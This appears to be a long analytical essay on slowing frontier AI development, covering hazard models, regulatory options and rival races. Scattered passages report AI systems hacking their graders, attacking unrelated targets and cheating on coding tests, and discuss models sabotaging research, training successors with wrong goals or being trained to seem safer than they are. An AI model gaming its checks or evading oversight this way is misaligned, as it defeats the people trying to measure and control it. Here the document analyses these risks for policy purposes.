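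This condition leaves out the benefits people lose by waiting. In the scenario, a 12-month pause at the start cuts the danger from 75 to 40 per cent. For someone who puts the danger at 5 per cent, the same proportional cut in hazard would lower it to about 1.9 per cent, or by roughly three percentage points. That is far more than the 0.22 points needed to cover the economic cost of a year's delay under the experts' growth forecast, but slightly less than the 3.4 points needed under Korinek's. So a pause could be worth its economic cost even at 5 per cent, if safety research is as productive as the scenario assumes.

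### How much safety a year could buy

Gan models a company that normally uses 45 per cent of its compute for customers, 50 per cent for capability research and 5 per cent for safety research. Its total compute doubles every six months. The 18 months begin when AI can fully automate software engineering and end when it outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Better models speed up the research that produces their successors, so the company covers the upper half of this range in the last three months, which also contain three-quarters of the danger.

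More compute speeds up the growth of safety knowledge, but with diminishing returns. Relative to its normal rate, the speed of learning is

0.5 + 0.5 × √(safety share ÷ 5%)

The first 0.5 represents learning that needs no dedicated compute, such as what a company learns by studying the models its customers use. If the company devotes all its compute to safety, safety's share of compute rises twentyfold, but learning speeds up only 2.7 times. The time needed to halve the later hazard falls from about eight months to 2.9 months.

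Gan then considers a regulator who wants to promise that the hazard will never exceed 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6 per cent for each of three companies. The regulator also wants to promise that no advance in capability will arrive more than 12 months late, because a longer delay might let a rival take the lead. That allows 30 months in total, the original 18 plus 12.

Without any safety knowledge, the final model would carry a state hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. The minimum time needed to bring it down is

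number of halvings = ln 57 ÷ ln 2 = 5.8

time needed = 5.8 × 2.9 months = about 17 months

If safety research is as productive as assumed, the work would take 17 months, comfortably within the 30. At 57 per cent of that productivity, it would take the full 30 months, and below that no policy can satisfy both promises.

The 17 months are also a minimum, because the figure applies only if the company spends all its compute on safety and none on building the model. Gan therefore tests a more realistic plan called "learn-then-replay". For the first 12 months, the company puts all its compute into safety research and capability stays the same. The company then follows its original development path, one year late. Its compute has quadrupled by then, so following that path takes an eighth of its compute instead of half, and the rest can go to safety.

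This plan has to control both the step hazard of the final advance and the state hazard of the final model. The two are equal in the scenario, so the plan needs one more halving. It fulfils both promises if safety research is at least 69 per cent as productive as assumed. Between 57 and 69 per cent, it is unknown whether any policy would work.

Learn-then-replay leaves a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe if safety research is as productive as assumed, and an 8 per cent chance if it is only 69 per cent as productive. Full speed leaves a 75 per cent chance in the main scenario. Comparing that with the 8 per cent figure slightly understates the plan's benefit, because full speed would be even more dangerous with the weaker safety research. In both cases, the plan would leave customers without service until the end of the 30 months.

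None of these results is a forecast. The 18 months and the one-year lead, like the 75 and 40 per cent figures, are judgments by the AI Futures Project. The rate of diminishing returns and Gan's division of the compute are also illustrative choices.

If development takes 36 months at full speed instead of 18, the two productivity thresholds fall only slightly, to 50 and 59 per cent, and learn-then-replay leaves a 7 per cent risk at the higher one. The results depend much more on whether early knowledge stays useful. If half of it loses its value by the time companies build the strongest models, learn-then-replay needs safety research to be about 7 per cent more productive than assumed. A year spent studying today's models could then be too little, even if researchers learned a great deal about them.

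### Pausing while compute grows

A pause in which nobody learns anything slightly raises the danger if compute stays fixed. But chip makers would probably keep producing chips during a pause. Gan shows that if the stock of chips keeps growing, even a pause without learning can lower the danger, provided it starts early enough.

A 12-month pause at the start adds 0.028 to the cumulative hazard while the company waits. The company then resumes with four times as much compute as it had when it stopped, so it moves through the later stages faster and spends less time with the most dangerous models. That saves 0.201. The change in cumulative hazard is

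0.028 − 0.201 = −0.173

which lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 70 per cent. The company reaches the final level only about five months late. If the pause starts after month 12.8, it raises the danger instead, because the company then spends a year with a model that is already quite dangerous.

This is a weak argument for pausing because it relies on companies going faster afterwards, which many people consider the main danger of a pause. They worry about a compute overhang, a stock of unused computing power that builds up during a pause and allows a sudden jump in capability when it ends. At Gan's rate of growth, a company would have four times as much compute after one year and 64 times after three. The AI Futures Project calls this unused compute "dry tinder" and warns that it could lead to very rapid progress if an international agreement collapsed.

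Whether the jump cancels the benefit depends on how danger rises with speed. Gan assumes that doubling the speed of progress doubles the monthly step hazard, so each advance is equally dangerous however quickly it comes. If haste makes each advance more dangerous, for example because testers have less time to notice problems, the jump could do more harm than the pause prevented. This seems quite likely for a very large jump.

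Growing compute can also make a long pause harder to sustain. In a companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan considers a rival that, at the start of a mutual pause, would need 12 months to catch up. After both sides have complied for two years, the rival would need less than six months, so the leader would have much less time to respond if the rival broke the agreement.

Some supporters reply that a pause that ends in an uncontrolled jump has failed. That is fair, but then a successful pause needs rules for what happens afterwards. Learn-then-replay includes such a rule, because the company has to resume at its original pace even though it has enough compute to go faster. Governments could also limit the number of new chips. The AI Futures Project has proposed "mutually assured compute destruction", so that nobody could use the stored-up compute to race ahead if an international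 agreement broke down.

### Early and late pauses

Even with growing compute, it is not obvious when researchers would learn the most. Stronger models may be more useful to study, and findings from them have less time to become outdated. But an early pause protects against more of the future danger. Gan compares these effects for a 12-month pause in which the company moves its compute for capability research to safety, then returns to its original pace. Without the pause, the danger is 75 per cent in every row of the table.

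| Productivity of safety research as models improve | Knowledge still useful at the end | Best month to start | Danger if the pause starts at once | Danger with the best start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Triples | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Stays the same | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Triples | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Waiting several months makes sense only if stronger models make safety research more productive and early knowledge also loses much of its value. Even then, choosing the best month lowers the danger by only three percentage points. The reduction is about six points if development takes 36 months at full speed.

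Bostrom's case for a late pause relies on a much larger increase in the productivity of safety research than Gan assumes. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, the risk falls by 5 per cent a year before developers have a superintelligence to study, and at a rate of 70 per cent a year just afterwards. Converted to continuous rates, that makes safety research about 23 times faster, while Gan allows it only to triple. Bostrom also treats the system as safe to study, but in Gan's scenario the strongest models are so dangerous that keeping them during a pause soon does more harm than good. The two would probably agree about timing if they agreed about how much researchers can learn from a very advanced system and how safely they can store it in the meantime.

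The AI Futures Project also thinks extra time is most valuable late in the process, when going too fast is more dangerous and AI systems are capable enough to help with safety research. But a government that waits for the ideal moment could easily miss it. It might change its mind, or officials might not agree that AI had reached the relevant milestone until companies had passed more dangerous ones. If three-quarters of the danger falls in the last three months, as in Gan's scenario, a slow decision could be almost as bad as no decision. Starting earlier would also give regulators practice and set a precedent.

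For these reasons, the group recommends trying moderate pacing now. It is confident that aggressive pacing should begin by the time AI can fully automate software engineering, but its members disagree about whether to begin it today.

### Whether 2023 was too early

Gan's 18 months also begin at that milestone. Members of the AI Futures Project gave median dates for it between 2027 and 2030. So "early" in Gan's results still means several years after the first open letter, and the results can't show whether companies should have paused in 2023.

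Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody had a good answer for what to do with the extra time. The models of that year could not act as coherent agents and were not capable of much deception or hacking. He compares studying their alignment to learning about human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Soon after the first open letter, Belrose (2023) made a related argument in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*. She expected a pause to bring on a "winter" in alignment research, in which researchers would accept plausible but false theories because they could not test them on better models.

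Others thought safety researchers already had plenty to do without stronger models. They pointed out that researchers could barely explain how models the size of GPT-2, released in 2019, worked, and had no reliable defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. The essay *We're Not Ready* argues that the world would ideally pause immediately. It puts the chance of transformative AI within a few years at more than 10 per cent, and says the world could not realistically prepare in that time. Better information security could take years to build, nobody can say when the necessary breakthroughs in alignment will come, and even decades might not be enough.

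Amodei's argument is convincing for experiments on deceptive or power-seeking agents, which researchers could hardly run without such agents. It is much less convincing for security, law and international agreements, since none of these requires an advanced model. But companies and governments could have worked on all three without a pause, and a six-month halt would have added little time to projects that take years.

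It is also hard to argue that a pause in 2023 would have directly increased the danger. The models of the time posed very little danger, so even slow research would probably have met the condition for another month of pause to be worthwhile. The better objection is that the pause would have delayed benefits, and perhaps used up political support, in return for knowledge that might not apply to later systems.

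Amodei now believes that time is extremely valuable, calling current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that was grading them. Researchers can now study such behaviour directly.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project doubts that the extra year or two Amodei hopes to gain would be enough for researchers to know with high confidence how to align a superintelligence. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, and wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the situation to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the driver needs to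 stop, not just slow down.

Companies have so far offered much less than a year. Anthropic has promised, as an experiment, not to use each new frontier model for capability research for the first 14 days after training. Lifland estimates that Anthropic doing this throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. A legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei also proposes, would delay it by about two months.

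### Whether AI speeds up safety research

Much of the case for pausing late depends on AI making safety research more productive. In Gan's scenario, doubling productivity would cut the minimum from 17 months to less than nine, while halving productivity would raise it to 34, more than the 30 available. There is no good measure of progress across the whole field, but several experiments in 2026 tested how well AI can do particular kinds of safety research.

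The most encouraging results come from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They gave AI agents the task of training small language models to avoid ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks. For each behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, reading earlier research, proposing and testing training methods, and building on each other's results. The best methods reduced all ten problems, and were also effective on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

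Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers for ideas and gave each up to eight hours to develop one. The researchers covered seven of the ten problems, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers received $150.

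The comparison favours the agents, as the paper acknowledges. The human researchers could not test and improve their ideas, whereas the agents' best result was the highest of roughly 150 scored attempts, so it was probably partly luck. The agents also had clear targets, because people had already chosen the problems and the tests that measured success. The experiment is good evidence that AI can speed up safety research when progress is easy to measure, but it can't show how much a better score lowers the chance of catastrophe.

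AI seems less able to replace people when the goal itself is unclear. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) studied agents that create new benchmarks and found that people still played a pivotal role, particularly in coming up with ideas. This is compatible with Chen and colleagues' finding that human ideas were no help, because the agents in that study did not have to decide what to measure. *Aligning Autoresearch* also found that current agents were not good enough at locating "hacks", places where a system has exploited a flaw in its task instead of doing what people wanted. An agent that misses hacks can't reliably check the work of other agents.

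*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) warns that automated research could make people too confident, even if no AI deliberately sabotages it. Researchers can't safely test whether a very advanced system is aligned by giving it the chance to cause a disaster, so they have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and judge how much it proves. People are often bad at such judgments, and an AI trained to win their approval may learn to make the mistakes they are least likely to notice.

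More research doesn't necessarily solve this problem. Copies of the same AI share training data and habits of reasoning, so they may all make the same mistake. A hundred studies that agree would then be much weaker evidence than they appear. In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that in alignment, a company might discover its error only after releasing a dangerous system.

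AI systems already show signs of unreliable work. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45 per cent of impossible coding tasks. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4 per cent of 1,601 records of their agents' work and excluded those cases, but they could catch them partly because the rules were clear.

False confidence could cancel much of the benefit of a pause. In Gan's scenario, a regulator might end the pause believing that researchers had achieved all 5.8 halvings. If two of those halvings had not happened, the final model would be four times as dangerous as the ceiling allows. AI may therefore shorten the time needed to find promising safety methods more than the time needed to check them.

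## How the form of restraint changes its costs

People who agree that AI development should slow down often disagree about what to limit. Governments could limit training, the compute companies use for research, the models they use for that research, or the danger they create. The best choice depends partly on how people learn about AI's dangers, because some may become visible only once people use the technology.

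### The value of waiting to learn

Option value is what it is worth to keep a choice open until more information arrives. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new technology has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and worth 100 units, and a 20 per cent chance of doing 300 units of harm. Nobody can undo the decision to adopt it. Adopting it now is worth

0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20

If a year of research would show whether the technology is safe, society could wait and adopt it only if it is. Suppose the delay costs 10 of the 100 units. Waiting is then worth

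0.8 × 90 = 72

The option to wait is therefore worth 52 units, even though waiting has a cost. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024) study this kind of problem, in which society learns about possible harms over time and may be unable to reverse them. They find that adoption should be gradual. If the harm is large and grows with the technology's productivity, a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly. Unregulated companies would adopt it too quickly because they don't bear all of the harm.

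The answer changes if people learn about the harm only by using the technology. In the example, society would face the same gamble after a year of waiting, but with less to gain. The gamble would then be worth 0.8 × 90 − 0.2 × 300 = 12 units, so adopting immediately would be better. Joshua Gans (2025) argues that learning through use generally favours faster adoption, especially if society can withdraw the technology when harm appears.

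A small trial may be better than either choice. If using the technology at a tenth of full scale for a year reveals any harm while causing only a tenth of it, the trial is worth 0.8 × 91 − 0.2 × 30, or about 67 units. This works for harms that shrink with the size of the trial, such as faulty advice or bad code, but an AI that escapes human control might do as much damage from one laboratory as it would in wide use. OpenAI's runaway agents revealed a dangerous tendency without causing a catastrophe, but nobody can count on the next warning being as mild.

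A regulator may not know in advance how evidence about a technology's dangers will arrive. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) look for the rule that performs best in the worst case across different ways of learning about those dangers. According to Gan's summary, that rule is an adaptive speed limit. It can stop a developer from continuing after a run of mildly encouraging results, and the regulator can raise it when better evidence comes in.

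### Four ways to slow American companies

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed four options for US regulation: a pause, compute shares, a lag, and a risk cap. It would start with the pause, which is the easiest to set up, then use either the compute shares or the lag, and work towards the risk cap, which is the hardest.

| Option | What an inspector must observe | How a company could evade it |
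|---|---|---|
| Full pause, with all compute serving customers | That no compute trains or improves models | Have a "customer" generate training data and send it back |
| Minimum compute shares: 70% for customers, 25% for published safety research | The purpose of each computing job, and whether the safety results are public | Label capability research as safety research |
| Nine-month lag on models used for AI research | Which model does the research | Pass off AI research by a newer model as testing or safety work |
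| Cap of about 1% existential risk a month per company | The risk itself, as outside assessors judge it | Train models to seem safer than they are, or press assessors for low estimates |

The AI Futures Project thinks the government could impose a pause with almost no preparation by requiring companies to use all their compute to serve customers. Companies would also have to agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data. Harsh penalties and protection for whistleblowers might be enough to enforce this, though the group would prefer auditors with the same access as employees. The main drawback is that no compute would be left for safety research. Allowing some safety research would fix that, but inspectors would then have to tell it apart from capability research, which is difficult because many projects contribute to both.

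Requiring companies to devote a minimum share of their compute to safety runs into the same difficulty. The group would make companies publish almost everything they do with that compute, so a company that secretly used it for capability research would pay the full cost and share the results with its competitors. But companies might keep their best production code out of safety experiments to avoid leaking it, which would make the research less relevant to their strongest models. The group would therefore start with a safety share of about 5 per cent and raise it to 25 per cent once the publication rules worked.

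The two minimums leave 5 per cent of compute for capability research. The group assumes that safety research would produce as much capability progress as a further 5 per cent. By comparison, the illustrative company in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) spends about two-thirds of its compute on capabilities. Larsen and Dean propose that companies log and classify every computing job, with an independent auditor checking the totals. They estimate that a 15 per cent cap on capability research from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year.

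A cap on research compute can be enforced only as precisely as auditors can measure that compute. In the longer version of the proposal, published under the same title, Dean and Larsen (2026) concede that the basic method would not withstand companies determined to cheat. They think additional measures could limit the auditors' error to about 6 per cent. If that means 6 per cent of all compute, a company could more than double a 5 per cent research allowance without detection. In Gan's model, where research speed rises with the square root of compute, this would make its research about 48 per cent faster. Under a 15 per cent cap, the same error would speed up research by only 18 per cent, so a looser cap may be easier to enforce.

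A lag on the models used for AI research has some unusual advantages. It delays the moment when an AI could sabotage research or train its successor to share its goals. The public would probably get each new model before the company used it for research, which would give society more time to respond. The lag also slows development most if AI research is accelerating quickly, so people who doubt that this will happen have little reason to object.

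A deployment lag does little at first. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge compute caps to be about as good as lags or slightly better. Setting politics aside, they would combine the two, because a cap slows research immediately and a lag has greater long-term benefits.

### The trouble with a risk cap

A risk cap targets the danger directly. If a company caught a model trying to give its successor the wrong goals, the best response might be to withdraw the model and fix the problem. A general slowdown would not require the company to do this. A cap would also reward companies for using safer but less efficient methods. In August, the AI Futures Project called a risk cap its best guess at the ideal system.

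But 1 per cent a month is an enormous risk. The US Federal Aviation Administration allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure condition per flight hour. One per cent a month is about one in 73,000 per hour, roughly 14,000 times higher, and the disaster could kill everyone. The group chose the figure by asking what the United States could achieve alone while staying ahead of China. It assumed a 40 per cent total risk across three companies.

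A monthly cap also doesn't limit the total risk. If three companies each ran a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe a month, the combined probability would reach 40 per cent in about 17 months. If the dangerous period lasted 30 months, the same cap would allow a 59 per cent probability. Gan points out that regulators could limit cumulative hazard instead, which would cap the overall probability.

By the end of November, the group's own blog had published an argument against relying on such a system for now. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) considers a similar rule, under which a company must convince outside auditors that a model is safe before deploying it. Nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case for a model capable of serious harm, so the auditors would rely on disputed judgments while companies pressed them to approve. Westover thinks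 the likely result is that dangerous development would receive official approval.

A rule about deployment can also miss dangers that arise before release, since someone could steal a model, or the methods for building it, from a company that had decided not to release it. Westover would start with a simpler stopgap, such as a six-month lag or a tight limit on research compute, and develop better ways of assessing risk in the meantime. This order seems right because an auditor can already check a compute cap, even though it is a crude measure.

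### What customers give up

When a company moves compute from customers to safety research, people get less AI service immediately. When it slows capability research, they wait longer for better models. Gan combines the two losses by valuing each month of service at

√(model quality × compute serving customers)

Because value grows with the square root of service, a fourfold increase in service only doubles its value. The table shows what customers would lose under two versions of learn-then-replay, Gan's plan in which safety research comes first. It does not cover the AI Futures Project's four options. Both versions keep the monthly hazard under the ceiling from Gan's scenario, but the cautious version would still do so if safety research were only 69 per cent as productive as assumed.

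| | Cautious version | Cheapest version |
|---|---|---|
| Initial period of safety research only | 12 months | 7.5 months |
| Customers' share of compute when development resumes | None | 39% |
| Service value lost over five years | 13% | 4.1% |
| Service value lost over two years | 100% | 52% |
| Chance of catastrophe if safety research is as productive as assumed | 2% | 8% |

The five-year losses look small because Gan expects AI services to grow so fast. At full speed, five years of service are worth 13.65 times as much as two years, so losing everything for the first two years removes only about 7 per cent of the five-year total. This assumes that compute keeps doubling every six months, which would multiply it about a thousandfold in five years. If growth slowed, the percentage lost would be much higher. A large gain four years later would also do little to help businesses and patients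 who already depend on AI, and a government would be unlikely to keep public support for a plan that cut them off for 30 months.

The gap between 13 and 4.1 per cent is the added cost of guarding against the possibility that safety research is less productive than assumed. Better evidence about its productivity would therefore be valuable even if it made no model safer, because a regulator who could rule out the worst cases could choose the lower-cost plan.

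Some safety research need not delay AI. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, compares taking extra compute for safety research from customers with taking it from capability research. If it comes from customers, new models still arrive on their original dates. In the baseline scenario, moving that compute to safety research early lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent if the danger is lower to begin with. That is within one percentage point of the result under the best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research.

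Whether to take compute from customers or from capability research depends on how much customers would gain when the strongest models arrive. If the gain is large, customers lose a lot from delay, so it is better to take the compute from them now. If it is small, capability research should give up some compute too. Avoiding delay is much less safe, with a remaining danger of 51 per cent compared with 2 to 8 per cent under learn-then-replay.

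### Why fixed shares and ceilings fail differently

Economists have long compared taxes on pollution with limits on its quantity. A tax fixes the price of polluting but leaves the amount uncertain, while a limit does the reverse. Gan finds a similar trade-off between fixing compute shares and capping risk.

If a regulator fixes the share of compute for capability research, new models arrive on the same dates whether safety research succeeds or fails, so the regulator knows the delay but not how dangerous the models will be. A hazard ceiling limits the danger by slowing development until safety research has made the next step acceptable, so the length of the delay depends on how productive that research is. In Gan's scenario, the ceiling uses 12 months of lead if safety research is as productive as assumed, 25 months if it is half as productive, and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive.

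Either uncertainty could make the policy fail. A government with a one-year lead might abandon a ceiling that turned out to require four years. Fixed compute shares would keep development on its timetable, but companies could then reach the most dangerous models without knowing how to control them. If safety research achieved nothing, Gan's version of the compute shares would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because existing models would stay in use for longer. A lag that used up the same one-year lead would raise it by 16.8 points, because most of the extra time would come late, when the models in use are most dangerous.

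Gan also tests the rules under ten different assumptions about how safety research works. Compute shares lower the chance of catastrophe in every case, by 15 to 71 percentage points, and so does a pause that moves research compute to safety, by 21 to 68 points. The ceiling has the best single result, a fall of 74 points, but in another case it raises the chance by 24 points. The lag's effect ranges from a fall of 36 points to a rise of 12. These results favour shares or an early pause for a government that knows little about safety research. The simulations also make the ceiling look better than it would be, because they assume that inspectors can measure the hazard accurately, and real assessors would do worse.

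### Plan A and an international ban

*AI 2040: Plan A*, an earlier proposal by the AI Futures Project, would slow AI development internationally, so the length of the slowdown would depend less on one country's lead. Countries would make all AI research public, which would let more people check its safety and leave companies little to gain from advancing capabilities. They could also modify data centres so that their chips could run existing models but not train new ones.

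Preparation would make such an agreement much less disruptive. If data centres were modified in advance, people could keep using today's AI while countries controlled new development. The group warns that otherwise each country might have to shut down most of its AI chips for a time, which would cut off services people already have. Full openness would also give away American companies' research secrets, although Chinese companies might steal some of them anyway.

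Some of the same people would go further. Westover favours seeking Plan S, an international ban on developing powerful AI until there is a science of how to build it safely, and mentions Plan A as a possible alternative. Lifland would accept either plan, and thinks pausing first would help show China that the United States is serious.

The earlier growth estimates give a rough idea of what a long halt could cost. If a halt postponed AI's effect on growth by ten years, the United States would lose about $41 trillion over that decade under the experts' 4 per cent growth forecast, or about $514 trillion under Korinek's 18 per cent. At $34 trillion for each percentage point of risk to American lives, the halt would have to lower the risk by about 1.2 points under the first forecast, or 15 under the second, to be worthwhile. This comparison leaves out losses after the tenth year and deaths that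 better medicine might have prevented, but it also leaves out lives outside the United States.

Compared with a ban, a slowdown that let capabilities rise gradually would preserve some growth and give researchers stronger models to study, but each new step would carry danger.

### Preparing without slowing yet

The Institute for Progress, a think tank that promotes faster innovation, responded to the July 2026 employee letter by proposing "if-then" pacing, which would not slow AI development for now. Regulators would first work out which kinds of automated AI research could cause severe harm and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move compute and staff to serving customers, building new applications, or making AI and society safer.

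IFP considers this caution reasonable because the evidence is mixed. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect AI research to be fully automated by 2028, and in a simple forecast by METR, AI does over 99 per cent of research tasks by 2032. But as of August 2026, the research group Epoch AI had found no recent acceleration in AI capabilities in its independent tests. IFP also worries that a frightened public could push politicians into badly designed rules, such as a broad ban on new data centres.

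It therefore recommends 23 preparatory measures that should be cheap or useful even if automated research never becomes dangerous. The measures must not hold back existing AI, put careful companies at a disadvantage, or create a regulator that others could easily misuse. For example, Congress would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, at least $84 million a year. Under the experts' growth forecast, a year's delay would cost $620 billion in its first year, about 7,000 times as much.

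The ability to slow down has option value. Developing it is far less burdensome than slowing down, so even a small chance of needing it can justify the effort. Leicht (2026) adds in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that policymakers will turn to a flawed version of pacing if nobody has developed a better one in time.

The option is worthless if the government uses it too late. Thresholds take time to set, and IFP itself asks how long policymakers would have if capabilities keep growing exponentially. IFP also wants Congress to secure more electricity for AI and make data centres easier to build. These measures would help companies develop stronger models as well as serve customers, so they could shorten the time policymakers have.

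A small trial could reduce this problem. The AI Futures Project recommends testing a safety share of 5 to 20 per cent now, so that companies and auditors find the loopholes before the rules matter most. Using a compute rule is a safe way to find its faults, which is not true of the technology in Gans's argument.

### The five principles in Amodei's essay

Amodei wants Congress to act sooner than IFP does. His November 2026 essay sets out five principles for legislation, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes in detail:

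- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine each model, and the government could block its release, training or internal use.
- Independent evaluators would work inside every frontier company with roughly the same access as employees.
- Companies would wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to improve its successors.
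- The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The first three would mostly reveal danger or stop a particular model, so how much they slowed AI would depend on what inspectors found. The waiting period is a much shorter version of the AI Futures Project's nine-month lag. A company could weaken the waiting period by splitting a large improvement into several small ones, none of which made the model "significantly" more capable.

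The table compares estimates of how much several measures would delay AI. The estimates aren't independent, because they all come from the AI Futures Project's blog or from calculations with its model. They also refer to different milestones.

| Measure | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week postponement of one training run | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day waiting period | 37 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
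| 60-day waiting period | 126 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 15% cap on capability research | About a year to an intelligence explosion | Larsen and Dean |

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) explains that the delay is small because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Postponing a training run delays ASI even less if the company's other research continues. Anthropic has moved its next run from November to January to improve security and alignment. The extra time may help with both, but it will hardly change when dangerous AI arrives.

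Most of the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain would therefore have to come from the fifth principle. He and Lifland disagree about how to apply it. One approach is to block models that pass a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety and security, but Lifland thinks limits on research compute are more promising, for the reasons Westover gives.

Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness, even if they comply with the new law. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei would let states pass stricter rules in most areas. To keep the United States ahead during a domestic slowdown, he would block China's access to advanced chips, chipmaking equipment and foreign data centres, and make American models harder to steal or copy.

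## What rivals do when one side slows

A pause by one company or country alone may only delay the benefits of AI if a less careful rival catches up and builds the same dangerous system. The pause's value depends on how fast rivals catch up and whether they slow down too.

### How quickly a rival catches up

A rival that copies or steals the leader's work also slows down when the leader pauses, because less and less remains to take. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan splits a follower's progress into its own research, which closes a fixed amount of the gap each month, and copying, which closes a fixed share of whatever gap remains. If the follower was keeping pace before the leader stopped, then

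catch-up time = original lead × (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u

where u is the follower's progress from copying divided by its progress from its own research when the leader stops. A follower that copies nothing makes up a six-month lead in six months. If copying provides four-fifths of its progress, u is 4 and catching up takes about 12 months.

The AI Futures Project estimates that the US leads by four to eight months and that China would take about a year to catch up. Both estimates can therefore hold only if copying provides 94 per cent of China's progress with a four-month lead, or 58 per cent with an eight-month lead. Nobody has measured that share, so the extra catch-up time is even less certain than the lead. Leads between American companies are also hard to judge from outside, because a company may use its strongest model only internally.

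A leader that slows down without stopping can stay ahead for much longer, as long as it advances at least as fast as the follower does through its own research. In Gan's scenario, keeping that pace takes less than 1 per cent of the leader's compute. Governments could also slow the follower by limiting its copying or its own research. A 10 per cent cut in either would add about 0.6 months to a 12-month catch-up time, so better security could delay the follower about as much as equally effective chip controls.

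### What a one-sided pause still achieves

In Gan's scenario, the chance of a global catastrophe is 80 per cent if both countries race. If the leader alone pauses for 12 months while safety research continues, the chance falls to 29 per cent. If both countries pause, it falls only slightly further, to 27 per cent.

But this assumes that the danger from both countries ends as soon as one of them builds AI that outperforms top human experts, perhaps because the winner can then defend everyone. If each country's development instead stays dangerous until that country finishes, the chance of catastrophe even with a 24-month mutual pause is 79 per cent, rather than 7 per cent. A careful country in the lead therefore needs a way to protect the world from the less careful one behind it.

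Some ways of slowing down can backfire. Two of the rules that Gan tests, a ceiling on monthly risk and a lag on the models used for research, reduce the danger from the leader's own models. But when a follower is racing, the ceiling raises the global chance of catastrophe from 80 per cent to 97 per cent, and the lag raises it to 87 per cent. Both rules slow the leader late in development, when models are very capable and the follower can catch up. Fixing the shares of compute at 5 per cent for capability research and 25 per cent for safety lowers the chance to 41 per cent, because it spreads the delay more evenly.

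A slowdown by one company reduces the risk less than a slowdown by all. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three equally advanced companies that each spend half their compute on capability research. If one almost stops this research, the others cut their share only to 35 per cent. The chance of catastrophe then falls from 75 to 57 per cent, whereas a rule that slowed all three equally would lower it to 6 per cent. The fall to 57 per cent assumes that each company creates a separate third of the danger. If only the most advanced model is dangerous, one company's pause does not lower the risk unless the others also cut back.

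### When a company stops only if its rival stops

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study that harder case. In their model, two firms advance their technology at the same speed, and each chooses when to stop for good. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. Advancing the frontier risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits forever. Once both have stopped, the risk disappears and they can keep selling what they have already built.

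Suppose, with invented numbers, that another month of progress would permanently raise a firm's profits by 3 per cent. If the month carries a 2 per cent risk of disaster, the firm will continue whatever its rival does. If the risk is 4 per cent, it would rather stop, but only if its rival stops too. If it stopped alone, it would lose ground and still face the same risk.

This race can only go so far if each firm sees immediately when the other stops. Suppose the firms are level when they reach the point where, for them, the risk of further progress outweighs the gain. Either firm can then stop safely, because it can predict that the other will no longer have a moving rival to keep up with and will prefer to stop too. Neither firm therefore goes past that point. That point may still be much too far for everyone else, because the firms count a disaster only as a loss of their own profits.

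If a rival is slow to notice that a firm has stopped, the firm loses ground and the danger continues in the meantime. If the delay is long enough, both firms racing forever becomes an equilibrium. Neither can then do better by changing its plan alone, and disaster is certain to happen eventually.

In the paper's main numerical example, if the unit of time is a year, racing leads to disaster after about one year on average. Racing forever is worth 1.2 times a firm's current annual profit, stopping without the rival ever noticing is worth 0.7 times, and both firms stopping is worth 10 times to each. Because mutual restraint is worth so much more, even a small chance that the rival will notice in time justifies stopping. Racing forever is an equilibrium only if news that one firm has stopped takes more than 15 years on average to reach the other.

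### Low trust, and how transparency can hurt

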